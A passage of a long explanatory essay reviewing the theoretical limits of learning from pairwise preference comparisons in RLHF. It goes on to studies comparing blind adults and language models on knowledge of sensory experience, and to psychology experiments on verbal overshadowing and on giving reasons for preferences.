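Comparisons leave a constant, b(x), undetermined for each prompt, but it does not affect how models compare here. Every model has to answer every prompt, so the constant adds the same amount to each model's total. The developer does need to know the size of the gaps between answers, on one scale for all prompts. In one illustration, one model fixes a critical medical error, worth 100, while another improves two other answers by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is better by 99.6 overall.

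The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF estimates the gaps between answers from how often raters choose each one, but Whitfill and Slocum give a case in which it gets them wrong. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerously wrong medical advice both win nearly every comparison, so the formula treats them as equally important. It would assign them gaps of 0.2 and 100 only if raters chose the answer with the spelling mistake 45% of the time and the dangerous advice about once in 10⁴³ comparisons. Even with a gap of 20, raters would choose the dangerous advice only about once in 500 million comparisons, so no dataset would be large enough to distinguish a gap of 20 from one of 100.

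They also object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which gives no frequency. This objection is weaker, because a reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs.

The missing information is lost because answers are compared only within a prompt, and other kinds of comparison can recover it without numerical ratings. Whitfill and Slocum derive the values r from preferences between whole models, which are themselves only rankings. Suppose the pharmacist had to choose between a good answer about the tablets with a poor rhyme and a poor answer about the tablets with a good rhyme. She would still be clicking on one of two options, but her choice would show which prompt mattered more to her.

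Judging whole models is slow, however, and Whitfill and Slocum think a rater might need weeks to decide between two. They instead ask raters how much they would pay for each improvement, and have collected more than 25,000 such judgements. They prove that enough such data always identifies the best model if $5 is worth exactly five times as much to a rater as $1.

### Compromise answers lose head-to-head contests

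A related problem arises when a model can't tell cases apart. Suppose again that five men send the same message about dizziness and one of them has a serious problem, but that the raters know each man's condition. In the four harmless cases they would narrowly prefer "carry on as normal" to "phone your pharmacist today". A model trained to follow the majority would learn to give that advice, although advising the phone call would be better on average across the five men.

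A rater who knew only the message might well do better here, because she would have to weigh the fifth man's risk before choosing. Telling raters how each case turned out can therefore make their comparisons more misleading, unless they also report how much better one answer was.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) builds a general theory of this failure. It treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. In its simplest example, the model can't distinguish three queries, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The table adds numbers consistent with this example. The last row uses the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, which here gives each strategy 2 points for a query where it is best, 1 where it comes second and 0 where it comes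 last.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Borda count | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total utility, but A wins the Borda count. C is a compromise that is not the best choice on any query but does well on all of them.

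The Borda count matters because RLHF reproduces it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit put options in the same order as their Borda counts. The reason lies in how the fit works. The loss is lowest when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted score r_i of option i therefore satisfies

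σ(r_i − r_1) + σ(r_i − r_2) + … + σ(r_i − r_m) = wins of option i, counting half a win against itself

where wins are shares of the comparisons with each rival. The left side rises with r_i, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. In the example, the fit gives A about 0.47, C 0 and B −0.47, and RLHF favours A.

Choosing A is reasonable given the rankings. If C were worth only 0.1 on every query, the rankings would be the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. Any method that uses only the rankings must treat these two situations alike. The wrong choice also loses little here, since A achieves 2 out of a possible 2.3.

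### How large the loss can become

The worst-case loss grows with the number of strategies. Researchers measure this loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method reaches, so a distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model with m strategies, and any algorithm that learns only from rankings, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least of order √m. This bound holds even with unlimited comparisons, perfect raters, and utilities that add up to 1 across all strategies on every query.

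Their proof works like a game in which an opponent chooses the utilities after the algorithm has committed itself. With 100 strategies it goes as follows:

1. The opponent divides the queries into ten groups. Strategy 1 is best on the queries in group 1, strategy 2 on those in group 2, and so on, with the other strategies following in a fixed order. A random division leaves the groups thoroughly mixed, so the model can't learn to tell them apart.
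2. The algorithm sees the rankings and decides how often to use each strategy. It must use at least one of the ten favourites no more than a tenth of the time.
3. The opponent makes this neglected favourite worth almost 1 on the queries where it is best, and everything else there worth almost 0. On all other queries, every strategy is worth about 0.01. Tiny differences keep these utilities consistent with the rankings.

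A model that always used the neglected favourite would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109. The algorithm's model averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.019, so the distortion, which is the ratio of the first average to the second, is at least about 5.7. With 10,000 strategies in 100 groups, the distortion rises to about 51.

The theorem describes the worst case, in which an adversary picks the utilities to exploit one particular algorithm. It gives no figure for a real model, since nobody has counted the strategies in one, and dividing a network into separate strategies is itself a simplification. The theorem also applies only when there are far more queries than the model can tell apart. If a model could recognise every query individually, it could use the top-ranked strategy for each, and rankings would be enough.

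### When raters' mistakes reveal strength of preference

A perfect rater's choices show which of two answers is better but not by how much. If raters err more often when two answers are close, their error rate shows how close the answers are, and earlier theoretical work found that RLHF can recover the best model from such errors. Zhao and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that developers can rely on it. A rater's error rate may not track how much is at stake. Even if it does, the developer has to know the exact relationship in advance, and under some relationships knowing it doesn't help.

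The last point depends on whether utility corresponds to the score r in the Bradley-Terry formula or to the strength p, which is e raised to the power r. The favourable results assume that utility is the score, so the percentages reveal differences in utility. If utility is the strength instead, the percentages reveal only ratios. A rater would then choose an answer with utility 0.9 over one with utility 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and would choose 0.009 over 0.001 just as often, although the difference in utility is a hundred times larger in the first pair.

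Zhao and colleagues prove that if utility behaves like p, the distortion can be of order m, even for an algorithm that knows every percentage exactly. This bound is larger than the earlier theorem's √m because that theorem fixed the total utility of every query at 1, while the new proof lets some queries matter far more than others. Nobody can tell from the clicks whether utility behaves like r or like p, because both produce the same percentages. A developer who relies on the formula to measure strength therefore needs some other basis for assuming how utility behaves.

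### A small amount of scoring repairs the worst case

Zhao and colleagues also point to a remedy from the theory of elections. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues had shown that a voting rule can keep distortion below a fixed constant, however many candidates there are, if it supplements the rankings by asking each voter roughly log² m questions about utility, where m is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, that is about 100 questions per voter (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant factor), while a full set of comparisons covers 499,500 pairs. A developer would need the extra answers for each query, not once for the whole model, but the number of questions still grows far more slowly than the number of possible comparisons.

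The extra information could be as simple as a flag on especially poor responses or a note of how strong a preference is. In the example of the five men, a flag on "carry on" in the one serious case would show the developer that the response was especially poor there, despite its four wins. Developers who already collect such notes may only need to change how they use them.

Two other remedies keep the comparisons but change the instructions. Raters could declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, which removes the four small wins for "carry on" and leaves the one large loss. Zhao and colleagues warn that this suits only tasks where a coarse measure of success is enough. Alternatively, if the developer already knows what a good compromise looks like, it can tell raters to reward one, but this does not help discover a good strategy that nobody has thought of.

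### Why raters may penalise careful reasoning

Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is a compromise strategy in this sense. A model that checks its work and changes course when it finds a mistake, which they call backtracking, takes longer on easy problems but solves some hard ones it would otherwise get wrong. The model often can't distinguish the two kinds of problem in advance. In the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's responses to ten questions, they found that most of the backtracking served no purpose.

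To test how comparisons would treat backtracking, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer questions from a mathematics benchmark (MATH) and a reasoning benchmark (LiveBench), ten times each. They discarded the wrong answers and, for each question, picked one correct answer with backtracking and one without. A larger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, then acted as the rater. Under instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT, it preferred the direct answer 78% of the time on MATH and the backtracking answer 22% of the time. On LiveBench, the figures were 52% and 41%. When the instructions simply asked which response was better, it preferred the direct answer 94% of the time on MATH and 70% on LiveBench.

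Some of this was a preference for brevity, because these comparisons set the shortest direct answer against the longest answer with backtracking. When both answers were the shortest of their kind, the direct answer won 78% of the mathematics comparisons under the brief instructions, down from 94%. It still won a majority on both benchmarks under both sets of instructions.

The judge's preference is reasonable on any one of these pairs, since both answers are correct and one is easier to read. The study is a fair illustration of the theory because each verdict is sound, but following all of them might remove a useful habit. It is not evidence about human raters, because a language model did all the judging. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a model on these preferences to see whether its reasoning got worse, and by keeping only correct answers they left out the problems on which backtracking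 helps. If raters saw ordinary pairs, they would prefer backtracking whenever it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and its overall win rate would depend on how often that happened.

### Pooling people who want different things

So far, all the raters have agreed about which answer is better. When they disagree, the fitted score combines their views with no record of who holds which. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include raters' knowledge of each man's condition and differences in their tastes. In both cases, RLHF combines the contexts by something like a Borda count, which can give a very different result from averaging utilities.

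Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can cost. In their model each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and chooses between answers x and y with the probability

P(x preferred to y) = σ( β · (u(x) − u(y)) )

The number β sets how reliably users pick the answer that suits them. If β is 5, a user chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each user provides a single comparison, then no method can guarantee a distortion below

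(β / 2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. The expression comes to 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10.

A numerical example shows where this floor comes from. Let β be 5, and suppose that a fifth of users can follow only a reply in very plain English. That reply is worth 1 to them and every other reply is worth 0. The remaining users get 0 from the plain reply and 0.1 from any other. The plain reply's average utility is 0.2, against 0.08 for any other. When it is compared with another reply, the first group chooses it 99% of the time and the second group 38%, which makes 50% overall. Every other pair of replies also splits evenly, because each user values the two equally. The data therefore look like coin tosses, and no algorithm can find the plain reply except by luck.

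The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, but its clicks deviate from an even split by only about four times as much (49 percentage points against 12). The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so the clicks understate the difference.

Real raters' reliability on this scale is uncertain. The earlier estimate that a label is right about 84% of the time implies that β times the utility gap is about 1.7. If the typical pair of answers differed by a third of the full range, β would be about 5. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the floor is neither negligible nor enormous. The floor is also still a worst case, and most groups of users will not have preferences that balance so exactly.

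Keeping track of who made each choice would weaken the result, even without cardinal feedback. In the example, users who chose the plain reply once would nearly always choose it again, while the others would be inconsistent. An algorithm that linked several choices to the same person could, in principle, identify the minority. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this, and for users who give two or more comparisons they prove the floor only for methods that meet a further condition, which RLHF does. Given many repeated comparisons from one person, the formula would recover all of that person's utilities up to a constant.

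The analysis also applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry fit, so if users behave as the analysis assumes, its top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

### The dispute over exponential distortion

RLHF's distortion can be considerably higher than the floor when developers limit how far the model may drift from the reference model, the version they had before this stage of training. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially in β. The table shows their construction, which uses three answers, with β equal to 5.

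| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Share of comparisons won against Z | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Z is the best answer, but suppose the reference model almost never produces it, and the limit on how far training can change the model keeps it rare. The choice is then effectively between X and Y. Suppose also that nearly all the recorded comparisons involve Z. The reward model's scores for X and Y then depend almost entirely on how each does against Z, and Y does slightly better because its few supporters choose it so reliably. RLHF therefore favours Y, although X is six times as valuable to the average user and would win 71% of direct comparisons with Y. If β is 10 and the minority who support Y is correspondingly smaller, X can be more than 600 times as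 valuable as Y.

The construction relies on raters comparing answers that the model would hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues noted this, and left open what happens when the answers that raters compare come from the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the mismatch between the compared answers and the model's own produces the exponential growth. They measure this mismatch by B, a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model produces it. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of RLHF is of order β times B, ignoring logarithmic factors. With no mismatch it is of order β, the best possible up to a constant factor. Their analysis covers a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards.

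The earlier theorem still holds, but the reply changes its practical lesson. The exponential case is of little concern to a developer whose raters compare its own model's current answers, much as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, but more of a concern to one that downloads comparisons of another model's answers. The lower bound of about β/2 applies to both.

A different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the floor exactly. Instead of scoring each answer, it looks for a model that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other model within the permitted distance of the reference. In the example it would favour X over Y, because X wins when raters compare the two directly. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the floor, whichever pairs the raters saw and however tight the limit on change. *AI Alignment From Social Choice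 Perspectives* (2026) reviews this result and confirms that it also holds for the usual form of the limit, a penalty that grows with distance. The exponential loss therefore comes from fitting a single score, while the floor applies to any method that learns only from anonymous comparisons.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

Pooled comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose three raters rank three replies to the man with the tablets, one short, one kind and one thorough. The first rater ranks them short, kind, thorough; the second, kind, thorough, short; and the third, thorough, short, kind. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer short to kind, two prefer kind to thorough, and two prefer thorough to short. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

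*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses such a cycle to explain what limits a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds majority implies a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores add up to 0 around a cycle, so no set of scores can fit all three majorities.

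A reward model can also fail because it does not notice a difference between responses. It first converts each response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then turns that list into a score. If two responses have the same representation, they must receive the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest possible loss splits exactly into two parts:

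excess loss = representation loss + agreement cost

The representation loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost from forcing the remaining preferences into a single order. A richer representation never increases the first, but it may expose more cycles that the model cannot fit. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the sum of the two was often lowest for a representation of medium size.

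The tradeoff is between two parts of the excess loss, and adding detail to the representation need not increase the total. In the example of the cycle, a representation that doesn't distinguish the short and thorough replies gives an excess loss of 0.038 per comparison, all of it from the representation. One that separates all three replies gives the same loss, all of it from the cycle. More generally, a reward model's scores need not depend on the extra detail in a richer representation, so with unlimited data and the best possible scores, the model can't do worse. Where an intermediate size did better in the experiments, the cause was presumably some limit on the data, the training or the way the model turned representations into scores.

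The result bears on the narrower complaint because a better reward model would not remove the agreement cost. Cardinal feedback might, because if each rater reported a utility for each reply, the developer could add the utilities up, and totals cannot form a cycle. But adding them requires a common scale across raters. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by how widely that rater's figures vary. This rescaling leaves each person's preferences unchanged but affects how much each rater counts in the total, so a rater who truly cared more about everything would lose that extra weight.

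### What the theorems take for granted

These theorems assume that each answer's quality can be expressed as a number, even if nobody can observe it. Zhao and colleagues say that without a utility there is no way to discuss what is optimal. Whitfill and Slocum derive their utility from four conditions on the developer's preferences, including that the developer can rank any two models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who cannot weigh democracy against material security. She would violate the ranking condition, and she has no hidden scale for a ranking to discard. If asked, she could name a price for each option, but it might reflect the pressure to answer more than anything she believed beforehand.

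The theorems also don't establish how often comparisons mislead developers, so only experiments can measure the typical loss. Even if no method always succeeds, one could succeed nearly always. In Whitfill and Slocum's small test, training on bare comparisons still picked the model that raters preferred in most cases.

Liu's complaint concerns an earlier stage than this mathematics covers. The proofs assume that raters read their utilities accurately, or with random errors of a known form, so information is lost only when raters turn what they know into a click. The same theorems would apply to a machine with no body and no past if it reported its preferences in pairs. The remedies don't address Liu's complaint either, because even a method with perfect access to a rater's utilities would reproduce any mistake she made about how bad a fall is.

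## Tests of how much bodily experience language transmits

A rater who has never had a bad fall may have heard from other people how bad one is. Polanyi and Liu give reasons to expect that such second-hand knowledge is incomplete. Psychologists can measure how much is missing, but only in learners who know the words for an experience they have never had. These include people blind from birth, who have never seen colour, and language models, which have never felt any bodily sensation.

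### What blind adults know about how animals look

John Locke argued that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with another 35 sighted people. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group had put them in the same pile. They correlated the blind group's shares with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern of grouping, and 0 would mean no relation.

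The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are white, while blind participants made no such colour groups.

Colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with one or two words, mostly the same ones, but gave long and varied descriptions of their shape piles. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but cannot reliably infer its colour.

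The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. Inference sometimes worked better than eyesight, since 55% of blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants said skin. It worked less well for telling apart animals of the same general kind. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears as larger than cows.

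Another possible explanation, from Locke's view, is that blind people have felt shapes but have never experienced colour. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully rule it out. In reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* that sighted people's talk is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the poor result for colour reflects what people happen to say rather than what language could convey.

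A later experiment makes Locke's explanation less likely. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested what people understood about why things have the colours they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the 20 blind participants named yellow as a common colour for a banana, while practically all of the 19 sighted participants did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar predictions about invented objects from an imaginary island, whose colours nobody could have memorised. The blind participants had learned how colour works more reliably than they had learned the colours of particular things.

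Language can even transmit an association that seems arbitrary. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, and *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age do too, though less strongly. But people don't always use the facts they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

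### Models that judge how alike two sensations are

Blind people can still hear, touch and taste. A language model trained only on text has none of these senses, so its answers set a lower bound on how much a learner can find out about them from writing. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) to rate how similar two sensations were. The prompts described each sensation in text, using web colour codes for colours, for instance. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

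| Sense | What people had judged | Highest reported correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Speech sounds | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

A model can score well without knowing much about the sense being tested. If a prompt describes two tones by their decibel levels, a model can judge how alike they are by subtracting one number from the other. The result for pitch is harder to explain this way, because Western listeners hear tones an octave apart as especially alike, and the models' ratings also jumped at exactly 12 semitones. Musicians write a great deal about octaves, so the models could have learned this by reading. The result would still show that text contains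 this fact about hearing, which is what the test was meant to measure.

A low score is not always a failure, because people may also disagree with each other. When Marjieh and colleagues split the people who rated consonants into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers had no such benchmark for taste or timbre.

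A model can also identify which colours are alike and still misname them. When GPT-4 was asked to name 330 colour samples from a list of 15 words, turquoise was its main answer for 46 samples, whereas it was people's main answer for 15 samples.

### Two measures that can disagree

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested in two ways how well models reproduce people's ratings of words. It used 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven are general scales, such as how good or bad a word's meaning is and how easy it is to imagine. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, including interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. The other five measure how strongly people experience it through actions of the foot, hand, mouth, head or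 torso. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling and how much through movements of the torso.

The first measure, a rank correlation, takes one scale at a time and checks whether the model puts the words in the same order as people do. The second looks at similarity structure. It treats a word's ratings as coordinates and calculates how far apart any two words v and w are:

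distance(v, w) = √[ (v₁ − w₁)² + (v₂ − w₂)² + … ]

Here v₁ might be the word's rating for the hand and v₂ its rating for the foot. Xu and colleagues then checked whether words that were far apart in the model's ratings were also far apart in people's ratings.

Suppose a model confused hands with feet, so that it rated "kick" as an action of the hand and "throw" as an action of the foot. Swapping the same two coordinates for every word doesn't change the distances between words, so the model would have a perfect similarity structure although both sets of ratings were wrong. High correlations for similarity, like those for pitch and colour, therefore don't guarantee that a model's ratings are right. Rank correlation of the ratings would reveal the confusion of hands and feet, but it wouldn't show that a model had rated every word a point too low, because the words would still be in the right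 order.

Both measures are hard to interpret without a human benchmark, because people also disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues therefore compared each model with individual people. They counted the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Parts of the body (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
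| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This test is lenient because it can miss a small shortfall. It is most lenient on the bodily scales, which had only 105 to 196 pairs of people to compare, against 22,730 on the general scales. Three of the models still failed on every bodily scale.

The two measures gave different results for the senses. On average, the two OpenAI models matched people's similarity structure almost as well for the senses as for the general scales, with a difference of about 0.02, but GPT-3.5 did not reach the human benchmark for any single sense. Both measures gave poor results for the parts of the body, where the match in similarity structure was about 0.21 lower than for the general scales.

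These scores are out of date, since the OpenAI models are from the first half of 2023 and the Gemini model was version 1.0. Xu and colleagues also tested the later DeepSeek-V3 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-4.

### Is the remaining gap one of data?

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on bodily movement. Writers may seldom mention which part of the body an action uses, or people may learn such things mainly by moving. Better data should close the gap if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, some of the gap should remain however much text a model is trained on.

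Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire. People saw pictures of the five body parts before rating words, while the models received only descriptions. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which also compared models with these human ratings, left out the body-part scales for this reason.

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 appear to show that training on images helps a model match human ratings. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, the rank correlation with people's average ratings on the vision scale rose from 0.27 to 0.76. In the published version, the models generally improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for 26% between Google's PaLM and Gemini. Xu and colleagues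 attribute this to training on images, which GPT-4 and Gemini had received and the other two had not.

However, GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, and the other evidence that training on images helps is mixed. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16), and suggest that richer training on text was responsible. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a later model built to handle images and sound, matched people less well than GPT-4 did. Its visual ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.70 between one person and another.

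Taste provides a better test of whether a body is necessary, since neither model had ever tasted anything and people's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for vision. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between one person and another, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. GPT-4 nearly closed the gap without being able to taste, so at least this gap came from the training data or the model's ability to use it.

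Researchers have also tried to supply the missing data by training models on human ratings. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a model on 2,000 ratings substantially improved its estimates of the age at which people learn words. The same approach improved ratings for the senses and for bodily movement, and the improvement carried over to other languages but only poorly to tasks in a different format. This suggests that the models partly learned how to fill in the questionnaire and learned less about the senses and movements it asks about.

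Even without extra training, the format of the task affects how closely models match people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, this time with 21 recent models. For abstract concepts, the models' lists differed greatly from people's in how they drew on bodily and emotional experience. The gap was much smaller when the models rated properties instead of producing them. The researchers also found features related to these kinds of experience inside Google's Gemma models. A model can therefore contain information that it doesn't use unless a question points to it, much as Connolly's participants knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them.

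Blind people have bodies but must learn about colour from others, so they offer a further comparison. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as an instruction manual and a fairy-tale book, which is colourful to attract children. Blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

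GPT-4's judgements of the difference between the two objects in each pair correlated at 0.60 with those of blind participants and at 0.23 with those of sighted participants, and the lower correlation could be due to chance. With only 30 pairs, the difference between these correlations is uncertain, but it fits the idea that learning about appearance from words affects people and models similarly. However, Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as a model trained on images. This disagreement shows how hard it is for outsiders to test the effect of a body or a sense on a commercial model.

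The evidence favours the data explanation for much of the gap in ratings. It also supports part of the other view, that language conveys relations better than particular facts, since blind adults understood how colour works without knowing that bananas are yellow. But the colour of bananas is easy to state in words, so their not knowing it doesn't show that language can't convey it. None of these experiments can show whether language conveys the experience itself, because a model that predicted every rating perfectly would give the same answers whether or not it felt anything.

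The experiments also don't show whether a body makes learning much more efficient, because none of them included a learner with no body and only a human amount of language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. Blind adults learn from far less language, but they have their other senses to help.

### From ratings of words to judgements of advice

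When Xu and colleagues first asked the models how much they experienced each word through the senses, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience it. The scores measure how well a model predicts people's reports. This ability is useful when developers are about to train the model on comparisons, because raters don't need to teach it from scratch that fainting is unpleasant.

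Of the general scales, the OpenAI models did best on how good or bad a word's meaning is, which is also the scale closest to a preference. Their rank correlations with people's average ratings were 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. At least for broad judgements of good and bad, this is hard to reconcile with Liu's claim that what survives in language doesn't even approximate human values.

Xu and colleagues consider whether RLHF gave the models some bodily knowledge, since raters may draw on their own experience when choosing between responses. They think any effect was small because a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. That penalty limits the overall change, but we can't infer from it what kind of knowledge the change contains, and they could not compare these commercial models before and after RLHF.

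Good predictions of word ratings may still be a poor basis for advising the man with the tablets. The people who rated how good or bad the words were were about 22 on average, and he is 70. Correlation is also a poor measure of whether a model gets the severity of an outcome right. A model can rank outcomes correctly and still choose the wrong advice if it misjudges how bad one of them is, as the rater did with a fall.

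Participants in these studies did not have to judge advice or live with its consequences. A participant who was wrong about whether hippos have fur lost nothing. If the man follows bad advice, he falls. Another person can accurately predict how others would rate that fall and still not judge the two answers as he would.

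## Laboratory studies of judging in words, side by side and without stakes

A rater compares two answers, while the man with the tablets will see only one. She reads about dizziness and falls rather than experiencing them, and she loses nothing if she chooses badly. Some developers also ask her to put her judgement into words. Psychologists have studied each of these conditions in the laboratory, mostly with faces, posters, gambles and consumer goods. None of these experiments tested RLHF, so they can only suggest how a reward model might go wrong.

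It matters whether a condition makes judgements noisier or biases them, because pooling many comparisons evens out random errors but not shared ones.

### Describing a face before recognising it

Polanyi's witness could not describe a man but could still pick him out of an identity parade. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that trying to describe someone can make a witness worse at picking that person out. As *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* recounts, participants watched 30 seconds of video of a bank robbery. Half of them then described the robber, and all of them tried to pick him out from eight photographs. Those who had described him did worse, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

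Twenty-three laboratories repeated the experiment, and their combined results confirmed the effect, according to *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*. Many studies had reused the original video, but *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* found the same drop in correct identifications with new material, among both younger and older adults. However, *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that descriptions sometimes help people recognise a face.

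According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research suggests that describing a face puts people into a detail-oriented way of looking, which they carry over to the line-up, and leaves the stored memory unchanged. A rater who has just written a comment on one pair of answers might likewise read the next pair with more attention to detail.

Unlike a face, though, a response already consists of words, so putting a judgement of it into words should lose less. The error also has no obvious direction. Witnesses who have described the robber tend to pick a wrong face rather than report that he is absent, so the effect depends on who else is in the line-up. If something similar happened to raters, it would probably add wrong choices in both directions. The reward model would then learn smaller differences in score between answers, without favouring one kind of answer over another.

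### Giving reasons for a taste

Explaining a preference is closer to what raters do, and its effect does have a direction. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and, believing the experiment was over, chose one to take home while nobody was watching.

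Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 chose a painting (95%), compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). The researchers phoned the students an average of 25 days later and asked, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

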